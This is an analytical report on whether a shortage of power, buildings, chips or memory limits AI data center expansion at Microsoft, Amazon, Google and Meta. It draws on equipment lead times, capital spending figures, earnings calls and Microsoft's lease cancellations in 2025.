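# Is Power or the Supply of Chips Holding Back AI Data Centers? What the Largest Cloud Companies Say

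## What must be in place before AI chips can run

Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centers on the largest scale: Microsoft, Amazon, Google (part of Alphabet) and Meta. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had AI chips it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", finished buildings with power and cooling (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*). Others in the industry say chips and memory are scarcer. Earlier that year, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported lease cancellations that suggested Microsoft had ordered too much capacity.

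A lot of money depends on who is right. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) puts the four companies' combined capital spending for 2026 at more than $700 billion, most of it for data centers.

### From bare land to a working server

A developer starts with land and the permits to build on it, and then has to find electricity, usually by applying to the local utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new load, and often has to strengthen them before connecting the site. Half of the data centers in the pipeline will need at least 200 megawatts (MW; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt, GW), according to BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*, a news report on findings by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Waits for a connection vary greatly by place.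 In November 2025 they were as long as a decade in northern Virginia, and Dublin had stopped taking new requests until 2028. The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data center capacity due for construction worldwide by 2030.

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by building gas-fired plants on site, but turbines also have a long waiting list. The turbine maker GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031, as Martucci reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). A site that makes its own electricity also needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and swings in load. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA calculated that a 100 MW load needs 130 to 170 MW of generating capacity, and it doubted that this route is faster at scale. Developers have proposed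 about 70 GW of such plants but have only 5.6 GW under construction, according to the newsletter currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, expect the first small nuclear reactors for data centers around 2030.

Grid electricity arrives at a voltage far too high for servers. Transformers in a substation lower it, and switchgear cuts off any section that develops a fault. Estimates of the wait for a large transformer vary. The average was 128 weeks, about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) put the wait at up to four years for high-capacity units, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts shorter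 waits of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. The estimates differ partly because they cover transformers of different sizes. Some figures may also be out of date, since The Next Web's average for July 2026 is 128 weeks, the same as Wood Mackenzie's a year earlier. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid*, from November 2026, reports waits of "more than three years" for some orders, so it would be risky for buyers of the largest units to plan on less.

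Crews can put up the building while the transformers are on order. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to the energy data firm Currence, cited in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). Satellite tracking in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The most aggressive schedule, at xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, aims for a gigawatt in 12 months (Quartz, 2026).

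However, Currence expected 30% to 50% of the large-scale capacity due in 2026 to come late. By its own count, only 5 GW of the roughly 16 GW due that year was under construction. If that count is right and construction takes 12 months, the other 11 GW could not open by December, and the shortfall would be closer to 70%. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, blamed delays on local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment.

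A building with a finished roof still needs power and cooling before it is a warm shell. The IEA calculated that by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, no bigger than a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Nearly all of that power turns into heat that the cooling system must remove. Epoch AI assumes in its construction timelines that 150 days pass between a finished roof and first operation, while crews fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. It allows more time where cooling or power is missing.

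Engineers then test the power and cooling systems. Giga Energy's *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers*, a vendor's account, describes how they attach load banks, which draw power as servers would, then check that the backup supply takes over when grid power drops and that the site keeps running if one generator fails. They also test the cooling before the chips depend on it. The last stage runs from a chip's arrival at the data center to its first use by customers, which Microsoft tracks as "dock-to-live time". On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it had cut this time by nearly 50% over the fiscal year in its largest regions.

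The chips themselves, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), have been relatively quick to obtain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that a purchase of up to $1 billion takes about half a year. It may now take longer, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to remain in short supply through at least the end of 2027.

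The table shows when each item would be ready if a company ordered all of them on January 1, 2027.

| Item | Lead time | Ready | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | about 6 months | July 2027 | Epoch AI |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average in mid-2025; some suppliers since booked through 2028 | November 2027, or after 2028 | Wood Mackenzie; The Next Web |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | 2028 to early 2029 | currentclimatedp |
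| Building | 12–18 months | January to July 2028 | Patrizio |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average | June 2029 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Gas turbine | 5 years | early 2032 | currentclimatedp |
| Grid connection, northern Virginia | up to 10 years | as late as 2037 | BusinessGhana |

A competent buyer reserves transformers years ahead and chips last, so that everything arrives when the building is finished. The danger comes in the final six months, once the company has committed to the chips. If a transformer is late or a cooling test fails, the chips sit in a warehouse.

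Idle chips are stronger evidence of a building that fell behind schedule than of a lack of power plants foreseen long before. A company that knew two years ahead that a site would have no electricity would be unlikely to buy chips for it, unless it feared losing its place in the chipmaker's queue. The memory shortage makes chips more likely to arrive before the building is ready, because buyers must order them earlier, when the completion date is less certain.

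### Four meanings of "short of power"

Executives use the phrase for at least four different troubles, and the remedies have little in common.

A region may generate too little electricity to meet peak demand, even if its power lines could carry any amount. New power plants fix this, as do agreements with large customers to cut their use when supply is tight.

Even when the power plants exist, a data center site may have no grid connection because nearby lines are full or the utility is still working through its applications. The American Public Power Association reported that Wood Mackenzie counted about 600 GW of US data center projects still looking for power in 2026, compared with 183 GW that had signed construction or supply agreements with utilities. The 600 GW figure overstates real need because many of those projects will drop out.

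Even when the utility is ready to deliver power, a data center may still be waiting for electrical equipment. Wood Mackenzie put the wait for critical components at 18 to 36 months. Buyers can pay to avoid further delay. Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher described manufacturers going back to customers who had ordered a year earlier and demanding 20% more to keep the delivery date, which hyperscalers paid.

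Electricity can also reach a site before the building is finished. More power plants would not fix this construction delay, but it leaves chips just as idle, and executives often group it with the other problems. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had been short of "the space or the power" for its chips, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, which could refer to any of the four problems.

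### How the spending appears in company accounts

Outsiders cannot inspect the warehouses, so they look at companies' financial figures. These include capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lasting assets, and guidance, which is a company's public forecast of its future spending or revenue.

Microsoft divides its capital spending into short-lived assets, mainly servers and their chips, and long-lived assets, chiefly buildings and sites that last 15 years or more. In the quarter to September 2025, each made up roughly half of the $34.9 billion total, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). In the quarter to June 2026, short-lived assets made up about two thirds of $41 billion, Microsoft reported. Spending on servers rose from about $17 billion to $27 billion, while spending on buildings fell. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, also said that higher component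 prices had raised the total, so the shift does not by itself show that the buildings had caught up.

Microsoft includes finance leases in capex but not operating leases. A finance lease is much like a purchase made with borrowed money, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. One way a lease qualifies as a finance lease under US accounting rules is by running for the major part of the asset's remaining economic life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%.

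In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease on a new building now covers 60% of the building's assumed life instead of 100%, so Microsoft can treat it as an operating lease and exclude it from capex. A 20-year lease would cover 80% and still count as capex. After this change, Hood set guidance for calendar 2026 at about $175 billion and said the company's investment expectations were otherwise unchanged.

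Low capex can reflect late buildings as easily as weak demand. A finance lease enters the tenant's accounts when the landlord hands over the space, so a late handover lowers the tenant's capex for the quarter. In October 2026, Herrera reported that Microsoft's capex had come in below analysts' predictions and that Hood had pointed to delays in capacity from third parties.

### What a month of delay costs

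Take a site with 100 MW of server power whose chips arrive before the building is ready. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* has a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to IT hardware. For 100 MW the hardware comes to $3 billion. Suppose it has a useful life of six years, or 72 months:

$3 billion ÷ 72 ≈ $42 million for each idle month

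That loss is about $1.4 million a day, assuming the equipment lasts six years. If it lasts four, the loss is about $63 million a month. A rougher calculation gives a lower figure. If the whole site uses 2 kilowatts per chip, 100 MW runs 50,000 chips. At $40,000 each, installed, they cost $2 billion, and an idle month wastes $28 million. The difference is partly because the 100 MW in this calculation also has to power cooling and other overhead, which leaves less for servers.

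The opposite case is a finished building that has no chips yet. The other $14 billion per gigawatt, for the shell, land, labor, and electrical and cooling equipment, comes to $1.4 billion for 100 MW. Spread over 25 years, that is about $5 million a month, and over 15 years, about $8 million. Idle chips therefore cost five to nine times as much as the idle building that would house them, which gives a hyperscaler good reason to secure more sites than it expects to need and give some up later.

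Neither sum includes lost sales, which may be larger. The $42 million also would not appear as a charge in the accounts, because companies normally start depreciating equipment only once it is ready for use. Outsiders' evidence of idle chips comes largely from what executives choose to tell them.

### Why executives' statements need checking

When executives say they are short of capacity, they are also speaking to investors, who welcome the news because it means customers are waiting to buy. On the July 2026 call, a Bernstein analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. Hood first said that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment", then added that Microsoft could slow its chip purchases if demand changed. The results give some support to the claim that demand exceeded supply. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 43% in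 the quarter and beat the company's expectations, which Hood attributed partly to new capacity that opened early and sold quickly. A company with plenty of unsold capacity would gain little from opening more. But the result would have been the same whether chips or buildings were scarce.

Suppliers also hear what buyers say publicly. A buyer can bargain better over chip prices if it says chips are plentiful, but it risks a surcharge like the 20% one Boucher described if it admits it is desperate for transformers.

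Governments and utility regulators decide on permits, grid connections and who pays for new power lines, so a company seeking a favorable decision has a reason to describe its problem as a shortage of power. OpenAI, for example, has called on the US government to build 100 GW of generating capacity a year and presented electricity as a strategic asset in the race with China, according to Tom's Hardware.

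## Executives who say power is the limit, and the case for chips

Nadella made his remark about idle chips on an episode of the BG2 podcast released on October 31, 2025. The host, Brad Gerstner, asked him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether they agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no chance of a glut of computing power in the next two to three years. Nadella answered that nobody can really predict cycles of supply and demand. He said his biggest problem was power, or "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". A company that fails at this may end up with chips it cannot plug in, and he said that was his problem at the time: "I don't have warm shells to plug into."

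In the answer that Tom's Hardware printed at length, Nadella did not say how many chips were idle, where they were or how long they had waited. Microsoft had spent about $17 billion on servers and other short-lived equipment in the previous quarter, which would buy up to 425,000 chips at $40,000 per installed chip. His answer is consistent with anything from a few thousand chips waiting for one late substation to a large part of a quarter's purchases.

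The press mostly treated Nadella's answer as being about electricity. Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that Microsoft did not have "enough electricity" for its GPUs, and TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* also described national grids stretched to their limits. The headlines had some basis, because Nadella did say "power" first. But he immediately corrected himself and named the speed of building instead, and "close to power" implies that there is power to build near. A late grid connection or a missing transformer could have delayed his warm shells, but nothing in his answer points to a shortage of power plants.

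Some accounts also attribute the phrase "not chip supply constrained" to this interview, but Nadella said it on an earlier BG2 episode, in December 2024, when he described Microsoft as short of power instead. He made this complaint before TD Cowen reported cancelled leases, so it was not a response to those reports.

### Microsoft's explanation over five earnings calls

On Microsoft's (2025) earnings call two days before the podcast came out, Hood said demand for Azure was well ahead of capacity. She expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026, the end of the fiscal year. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," she told analysts. Nadella said the company would increase its AI capacity by over 80% that fiscal year and roughly double its data centers in two years.

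Hood also announced that Microsoft would spend more on processors, even though it had chips it could not plug in. Timing probably explains this, because she described the shortage of "the space or the power" as a problem of the past few years and said Microsoft was turning to buying processors now that more buildings were on the way. Nadella, however, described the shortage as a current problem.

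Two other statements on the call make a huge stockpile unlikely. Nadella said Microsoft buys some of each year's chips instead of filling all its space with one generation. Hood said the processors and storage for large contracts come in only when the contracts start.

The table shows what the company said on the next four calls. The last row comes from Herrera and from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October 2026 call.

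| Call | Capacity | Dock-to-live time for new GPUs | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | AI capacity to grow by over 80% in the fiscal year | no figure | until at least June 2026 |
| January 28, 2026 | nearly 1 GW added in the quarter | no figure | demand above supply |
| April 29, 2026 | another 1 GW | down nearly 20% since January | until at least the end of 2026 |
| July 29, 2026 | another 1 GW | down nearly 50% over the fiscal year | demand above supply |
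| October 28, 2026 | 24 data centers added in the quarter | down about 20% in the quarter, for Nvidia's GB300 | demand above supply |

Microsoft added close to 3 GW in the nine months after the podcast, so the chips Nadella had in mind were probably installed fairly soon. The dock-to-live figures are harder to interpret because they cover only the largest regions and Microsoft gives them as percentages. A cut of 50% could mean 20 days down to 10 or 100 down to 50. The figures also cover overlapping periods and different chips, so they can't be added together, and they may leave out chips that wait in a warehouse before going to their data center.

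In January 2026, buildings still limited how fast Microsoft could add capacity. When an analyst asked how quickly new capacity would arrive, Hood said that the company needed "power and land and facilities" and would install processors as soon as the facilities were done (Microsoft, 2026). She also warned that rising memory prices would affect capital spending.

By April, analysts were asking about components. Karl Keirstead of UBS asked how Microsoft would work through "physical component constraints" to spend what he estimated at $120 billion in the second half of the year. Hood said she felt "quite good" about it. Part of the task was getting capacity online, she explained, but much of it was shorter-term work, such as getting processors and storage in place (Microsoft, 2026).

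Nadella said on the same call that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin had come online six weeks early and had started earning revenue sooner as a result. The company must have had chips for it by then, which is decent evidence that the building rather than chips was the limit there. However, Fairwater is a flagship site and was probably among the first to get chips.

In July Hood told analysts that "there are still constraints in the system" and cited spot market prices, without specifying which market. If she meant GPU rentals, high prices show that working chips are scarce, but not whether the cause is a shortage of chips or of buildings with power, because the rent covers both. Most of her answer was about getting more work from existing processors and plugging in new ones faster, which would help whatever the company was short of.

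By October 2026, some of Microsoft's delays came from other companies. Its contracts to rent GPUs from outside providers had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to AlphaSense. The same month, Microsoft left an AI data center project in the UK because of electricity delays (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). That is a much clearer case of power stopping a project than anything Nadella described on the podcast.

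### Amazon, Google and Meta

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, moved power to the top of his list of constraints during 2025. On the February 6 earnings call, he first mentioned slow chip deliveries from outside suppliers, then the launch of Amazon's own Trainium2 chip, power, and a shortage of motherboards. On July 31, he called power the single biggest constraint and said chips and other server components also ran short from time to time.

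On October 30, the day before Nadella's podcast came out, Jassy said that power was perhaps the industry's bottleneck and that it might move to chips at some point. Amazon had added more than 3.8 GW of power in the previous twelve months. A move to chips would be a return to what Jassy described in February, when he named them as the main constraint, though part of the problem then was that Amazon was bringing a new chip of its own into service.

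On Alphabet's call of February 4, 2026, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, who heads Google and its parent company Alphabet, what kept him up at night. Pichai said it was computing capacity, and listed power, land and the supply chain as limits. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do, but it still needs other companies to make the chips and supply the memory.

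Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024 that the GPU shortage was easing and that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. He expected permits for new power plants and transmission lines to take years.

On Meta's call of October 29, 2025, he described the pace of building as Meta's choice. He wanted to build capacity early and, if that turned out to be too much, slow down until Meta had grown into it. On January 28, 2026, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said she expected Meta to remain short of capacity through much of the year, until more of its own facilities came online. A facility comes online only when it has both power and servers, so although her statement suggests a shortage of buildings, a shortage of chips could also be contributing.

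### The case for chips and memory

The most direct claim that chips are the limit came from C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. On TSMC's call of January 15, 2026, an analyst asked whether a lack of power would hold back data centers. Wei replied that he had asked cloud companies the same question. They told him that they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips.

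Both sides in that conversation had a motive to say that chips were the limit. TSMC benefits if investors believe that demand exceeds its output, and a cloud company that wants more chips has an incentive to tell TSMC that chip supply is the holdup. But the claim about early planning is plausible, given the waits for grid connections and large transformers, and a buyer that started so early could well end up waiting for chips instead.

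Memory makers gave more specific figures. SK Hynix, the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire 2026 output. In December 2025, Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of demand from several key customers. New memory factories take years to build, which is consistent with the IEA's forecast of a shortage through at least the end of 2027.

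Microsoft's budget gives an idea of what the shortage costs. In April 2026 Hood attributed about $25 billion of that year's planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices. About two thirds of spending was going to servers and other short-lived equipment at the time. If that share held for the year:

$190 billion × 2/3 ≈ $127 billion for equipment

$127 billion − $25 billion = $102 billion at the old prices

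Microsoft was therefore paying about 25% more for the same equipment. In the quarter to September 2026, it spent $45.2 billion, of which roughly three quarters, or about $34 billion, went on short-lived equipment. That was twice the figure of a year earlier, partly because memory and storage cost more.

Consumers were affected too. Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licenses fell 22% in that quarter, and Nadella blamed PC prices, which had risen with the cost of memory and storage, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*. Memory was probably only part of the reason. In April, Hood forecast a similar fall and attributed about 6 percentage points to each of three causes: memory prices, PC makers using up their stocks of licenses, and unusually strong sales the year before.

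When a part is scarce, the buyers who can pay most tend to get it, while PC makers and small cloud companies wait, so high prices do not prove that a hyperscaler is short of the part. Hood's confidence in April, taken at face value, suggests that the memory shortage had so far raised Microsoft's costs more than it had reduced its supply of servers.

Microsoft's rationing of GPUs is another argument that chips are in short supply. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, gets chips before Azure customers do. Hood had already described this policy in October 2025, when she said that Copilot, security products and the programming platform GitHub came first, that Microsoft's own researchers also had priority, and that Azure bore most of the shortfall.

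In January she said that if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, its growth would have been over 40%, compared with the 39% that Microsoft reported. "Over 40%" sets no upper limit, so the lost growth may have been much more than one point.

The rationing shows that Microsoft was short of working GPUs, but it is weak evidence of the cause. A working GPU needs a building, power and cooling, so Microsoft would still have to divide its working GPUs between Copilot and Azure if it had thousands more uninstalled in a warehouse.

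### How both sides can be right

A company can be short of chips and short of buildings at once, because the two have to meet at the same site. At each site it can run only as many servers as the smaller of the two allows:

usable capacity = the sum, over all sites, of the smaller of (powered space, chips)

Suppose a company has two sites. Site A has space for 100 MW of servers but chips for only 60 MW. Site B has space for only 40 MW but chips for 80 MW. The company has 140 MW of space and 140 MW of chips in total, but it can run only 60 + 40 = 100 MW. Site A's manager can correctly complain about empty halls while Site B's manager correctly complains about idle chips. Moving 40 MW of chips from B to A would solve the problem, provided that A's cooling can handle them and no customer needs them at B.

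The limit can also change over time. A building takes 12 to 18 months to complete, and GPUs have taken about six months to arrive. The buildings ready in late 2025 were therefore based on decisions from around mid-2024, while the chips arriving then were ordered in spring 2025. If demand jumped in between, chips would arrive before there was room for them, which fits what Nadella described.

But if high-end memory takes one to two years to arrive, a building started on the day the memory is ordered may be finished first. A long wait also makes it harder for Microsoft to slow its chip purchases at short notice, which Hood said it could do.

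The best evidence would be how many chips each company has paid for but not switched on, and how much powered space it has with no servers in it. None of the four publishes these numbers, but prices are a rough substitute. If rents for empty, powered data center space rise faster than chip and memory prices, the space is probably scarcer than the components, and vice versa. GPU rental prices don't help, because they cover both the chips and the space.

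Dock-to-live times can also help show whether chips or buildings are the limit. When chips are scarce, crews can install them on arrival because finished halls are ready, but when buildings are late, delivered chips have to wait. Microsoft's dock-to-live time fell by nearly 50% over the year to June 2026, as one would expect if its buildings were catching up with its chips. However, Hood credited better processes, which would cut the time in either case. Microsoft received its first GPUs of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in the quarter to September 2026. If they take much longer to go live than the GB300s, late buildings could be the cause, but so could the usual difficulty of installing a new design.

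## Microsoft's cancelled leases in 2025: too much capacity or late buildings?

Microsoft was giving up data center space eight months before Nadella complained that he had no warm shells for his chips. TD Cowen analysts Michael Elias, Cooper Belanger and Gregory Williams reported this based on channel checks, which are inquiries among a company's suppliers, landlords and customers. Such checks can reveal a change of plan long before it appears in the accounts, but a landlord who loses a tenant knows about one deal and may have to guess at the reason.

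### What TD Cowen reported

On February 21, 2025, the analysts reported that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two private data center operators. Microsoft was also turning fewer statements of qualification into leases and had moved much of its planned foreign spending to the US, according to Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases*. A statement of qualification sets out the terms of a future lease, and close to 100% of these statements lead to a lease. Zitron explains in *Power Cut* that landlords generally treat one as a signal to start building. Earlier channel checks had found that Microsoft let letters of intent for more than 1 GW expire and walked away from at least five parcels of land.

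The analysts were more cautious about the cause than many headlines suggested. They said they did not yet know as much as they would like about why Microsoft was cancelling leases, and that their first reaction was that it was "potentially" in oversupply (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). The following Monday, they linked the pullback to OpenAI's move toward other providers, including Oracle, and called the overall effect on demand for leased data centers "net neutral".

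Their March 26 note had a much larger number. According to the passage quoted in Heatmap's *Why Are AI Stocks Falling Again?* (2025), Microsoft had walked away from more than 2 GW over six months that was "in process to be leased". It had also deferred and cancelled existing leases in the US and Europe in the month before the note, but the passage does not give the amount. Some coverage mistakenly merged the two and described 2 GW of cancelled leases. Adding the 2 GW to the February figures would also be wrong, because the six months go back to September 2024 and probably include some of the same deals.

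Outlets disagree about where Google and Meta took over the capacity Microsoft gave up. The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft abandoned data centre projects* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's text, reports that both did so in Europe, and DCD (2025) repeated this. Babu and Lamba's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Reuters, 2025) reports that Google took over capacity abroad and Meta did in the US. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* reports the same, and its reporter had the analysts' note, so Bloomberg's version is probably a mistake.

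Estimates of the pullback's size vary just as much. Zitron put it at 14% by dividing the 1 GW of expired letters by Microsoft's estimated 7 GW of capacity. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* put it at about 1% by comparing only the cancelled leases with an estimated 20 GW of leased power. The 20 GW looks far too high, since the research firm SemiAnalysis counted about 5 GW of binding leases on space due to open between 2025 and 2028 (Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025, *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*). The leases cancelled in February were about 4% of that total. Microsoft mostly gave up options and kept its contracts.

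### How Microsoft replied

Microsoft declined to comment on the February note but said it still planned to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year to June 2025. A spokesperson said the company might "strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas" but would grow strongly in all regions. Microsoft used the same wording in March. In April, Noelle Walsh, president of its cloud operations, confirmed that the company was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects", according to CFO Dive.

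Microsoft's $80 billion budget is consistent with TD Cowen's findings, because finance leases count toward capex only when the space is handed over, so space due in 2027 was never part of that budget. For the same reason, Microsoft could have kept to the budget and still changed its long-term forecast. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, thought the February cancellations looked like "business as usual" for a company of Microsoft's size, since many of the leases had never been signed.

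Microsoft took questions about the leases on its April 30 earnings call (Microsoft, 2025). Nadella said the company had always adjusted how fast it built and leased, and that it needed power "in specific places". Hood explained that when Nadella talked about being short of power, "he's really talking about data center space". She had hoped supply would match demand by the end of June, but now expected AI capacity to stay short for longer.

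### Four explanations for the pullback

Microsoft may have overestimated demand. SemiAnalysis estimated that it signed more than 60% of all new leases for ready-to-use data center space from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, so it could have leased much more than it needed. Zitron argued that Microsoft could see its own AI sales, and that a company expecting strong growth would not drop sites that take years to develop.

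Microsoft's own construction provides better evidence for this explanation. Patel and colleagues found that the company had frozen 1.5 GW of projects due in 2025 and 2026, even though their research indicated that the sites had secured power and all necessary approvals. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft halted projects on three sites it owned in Ohio and set aside two of them for farmland. Late landlords therefore can't explain those halts. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Data Center Pause Caught Ohio Officials by Surprise* (2025) reports that the city of Heath had signed agreements to improve roads and water lines for one of the sites only two months earlier.

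Another explanation is that Microsoft lost, or gave up, OpenAI's training work. In January 2025 it agreed to let OpenAI use other cloud providers for business Microsoft did not want. Goldstein (2025) reported in *The research note that's raising eyebrows* that TD Cowen believed Microsoft had leased space to meet a forecast that included more OpenAI work. TD Cowen also believed that some of this space was "not fungible to cloud", meaning ordinary cloud customers could not easily use it. A remote site designed for one huge training cluster may be a poor place to run a European bank's software, so Microsoft could have too much space for training and too little for other customers. By March TD Cowen's analysts attributed the pullback "largely" to Microsoft's decision not to support more OpenAI training.

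Nadella gave a similar account in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel. He said Microsoft did not want to be "a hoster for one company" and needed a fleet that could serve many customers and models around the world, though he had an obvious reason to present lost business as a choice.

In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) agreed that the pullback was partly a choice but argued that slow construction also drove OpenAI away. The first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site was still not running more than two years after work began, while Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, took about 16 months. If they are right, delays in Microsoft's own buildings helped cause the pullback.

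Microsoft may also have been moving its spending elsewhere. A shift from foreign countries to the US could explain the cancelled leases in Europe but not those in the US, and by November Nadella was saying he might prefer to build in the United Arab Emirates, India or Europe. A shift from buildings to servers fits better. Executives had said to expect one, and Nadella argued that each new generation of Nvidia chips needs different power and cooling, so building several gigawatts at once would lock Microsoft into one design. The share of capital spending that went to buildings did fall, though only after September 2025. One would expect such a delay after a drop in new leases, but the fall is better evidence of how Microsoft spent its money than of why it needed less space.

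Landlords may also have delivered buildings late. De Sa-Mota (2025), summarizing TD Cowen's channel checks in *AI Daily*, writes that the cancellations were "specifically tied to supply chain and/or power delivery delays" that pushed back opening dates. The same checks found Microsoft looking for more space in markets where it already had data centers, which suggests it did not have too much capacity everywhere.

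### Were the power delays an excuse?

Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025) reports that Microsoft cited power and facility delays to justify the cancellations. It also reports that TD Cowen called this "the same tactic" Meta had used to leave several US leases after cutting a $4 billion spending program for the metaverse.

If late power was the real reason Microsoft cancelled the leases, the cancellations support Nadella's later complaint that finished buildings were scarce. If it was a pretext, Microsoft had too much space and was looking for a way out of its contracts.

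The delays were probably real, and they probably also suited Microsoft. A tenant normally can't leave a signed lease just because its forecast has changed, but a missed delivery date often gives it the right to terminate. A landlord about to lose such a large tenant would probably contest an invented delay. But a tenant desperate for space usually keeps a late building, because a replacement ordered now would take even longer. Microsoft's decision to terminate suggests it could manage without these sites.

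Microsoft also didn't need such an excuse to drop most of the capacity it gave up, because that capacity was only under letters of intent, which are usually non-binding. The leases cancelled in February came to about a tenth of the 2 GW reported in March. Late power may also have deterred Microsoft from some of the unsigned sites, but other companies wanted them.

### What happened next

Ontiveros and colleagues reported that Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, among others, took the sites Microsoft abandoned. That is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide glut or with the sites having no realistic prospect of power. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft itself, which could still have had more space than it needed.

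Microsoft's shortage continued into the autumn, when Nadella remarked on idle chips. The abandoned leases probably did not cause it, since Patel and colleagues estimated that the leasing slowdown would affect capacity only from 2027. The construction freeze is a more likely cause because it covered sites due in 2025 and 2026.

Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* guessed that the idle chips were meant for the paused sites in Wisconsin and Ohio. They were unlikely to be meant for Ohio, because the projects there were at an early stage. But if SemiAnalysis is right about the freeze, some of the frozen 1.5 GW could have been ready by October 2025, and Microsoft's lack of warm shells was partly its own doing.

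Starting in September 2025, Microsoft rented large amounts of capacity from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. Its commitments reached about $33 billion by early October, according to Tom's Hardware, and passed $60 billion by November 4, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). The table lists the largest known contracts from those months and also draws on The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), a trade report reposted by BeBeez, and CryptoRank.

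| Neocloud | Date | Value | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | September 2025 | up to $17.4 billion over five years | GPU capacity in Vineland, New Jersey | The Energy Mag |
| Nscale | several deals, including Norway in September 2025 | about $23 billion, of which $14 billion for Texas and $6.2 billion for Norway | about 200,000 GB300 chips in the UK, Norway, Portugal and Texas | Bloomberg; BeBeez |
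| IREN | November 2025 | $9.7 billion over five years | GPUs in Childress, Texas, installed through 2026 | CryptoRank |
| Lambda | November 2025 | "multi-billion-dollar" | not disclosed | BeBeez |

At 2 kilowatts per chip, the Nscale deals alone cover about 400 MW, twice what Microsoft had cancelled in February. Microsoft also seems to have needed capacity urgently, since it committed nearly $7 billion upfront to Nebius, about 40% of the contract's maximum value, and owes that amount whether or not it uses the chips. The Nebius capacity was reportedly for Microsoft's own AI teams, leaving more of the company's own data centers free for customers.

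Like GPU rental prices, these contracts cover both chips and space, so they do not directly show which one Microsoft lacked. For the IREN deal, IREN was buying $5.8 billion of equipment from Dell, equal to about 60% of the contract's value. But Microsoft buys large numbers of the same chips itself, so it probably signed the deal mainly to get a site with power that could open in 2026.

Microsoft was also signing ordinary leases again. Its leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $329.1 billion a year later, BTW Media reported. Some still depend on conditions in the contracts.

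### Was the pullback a mistake?

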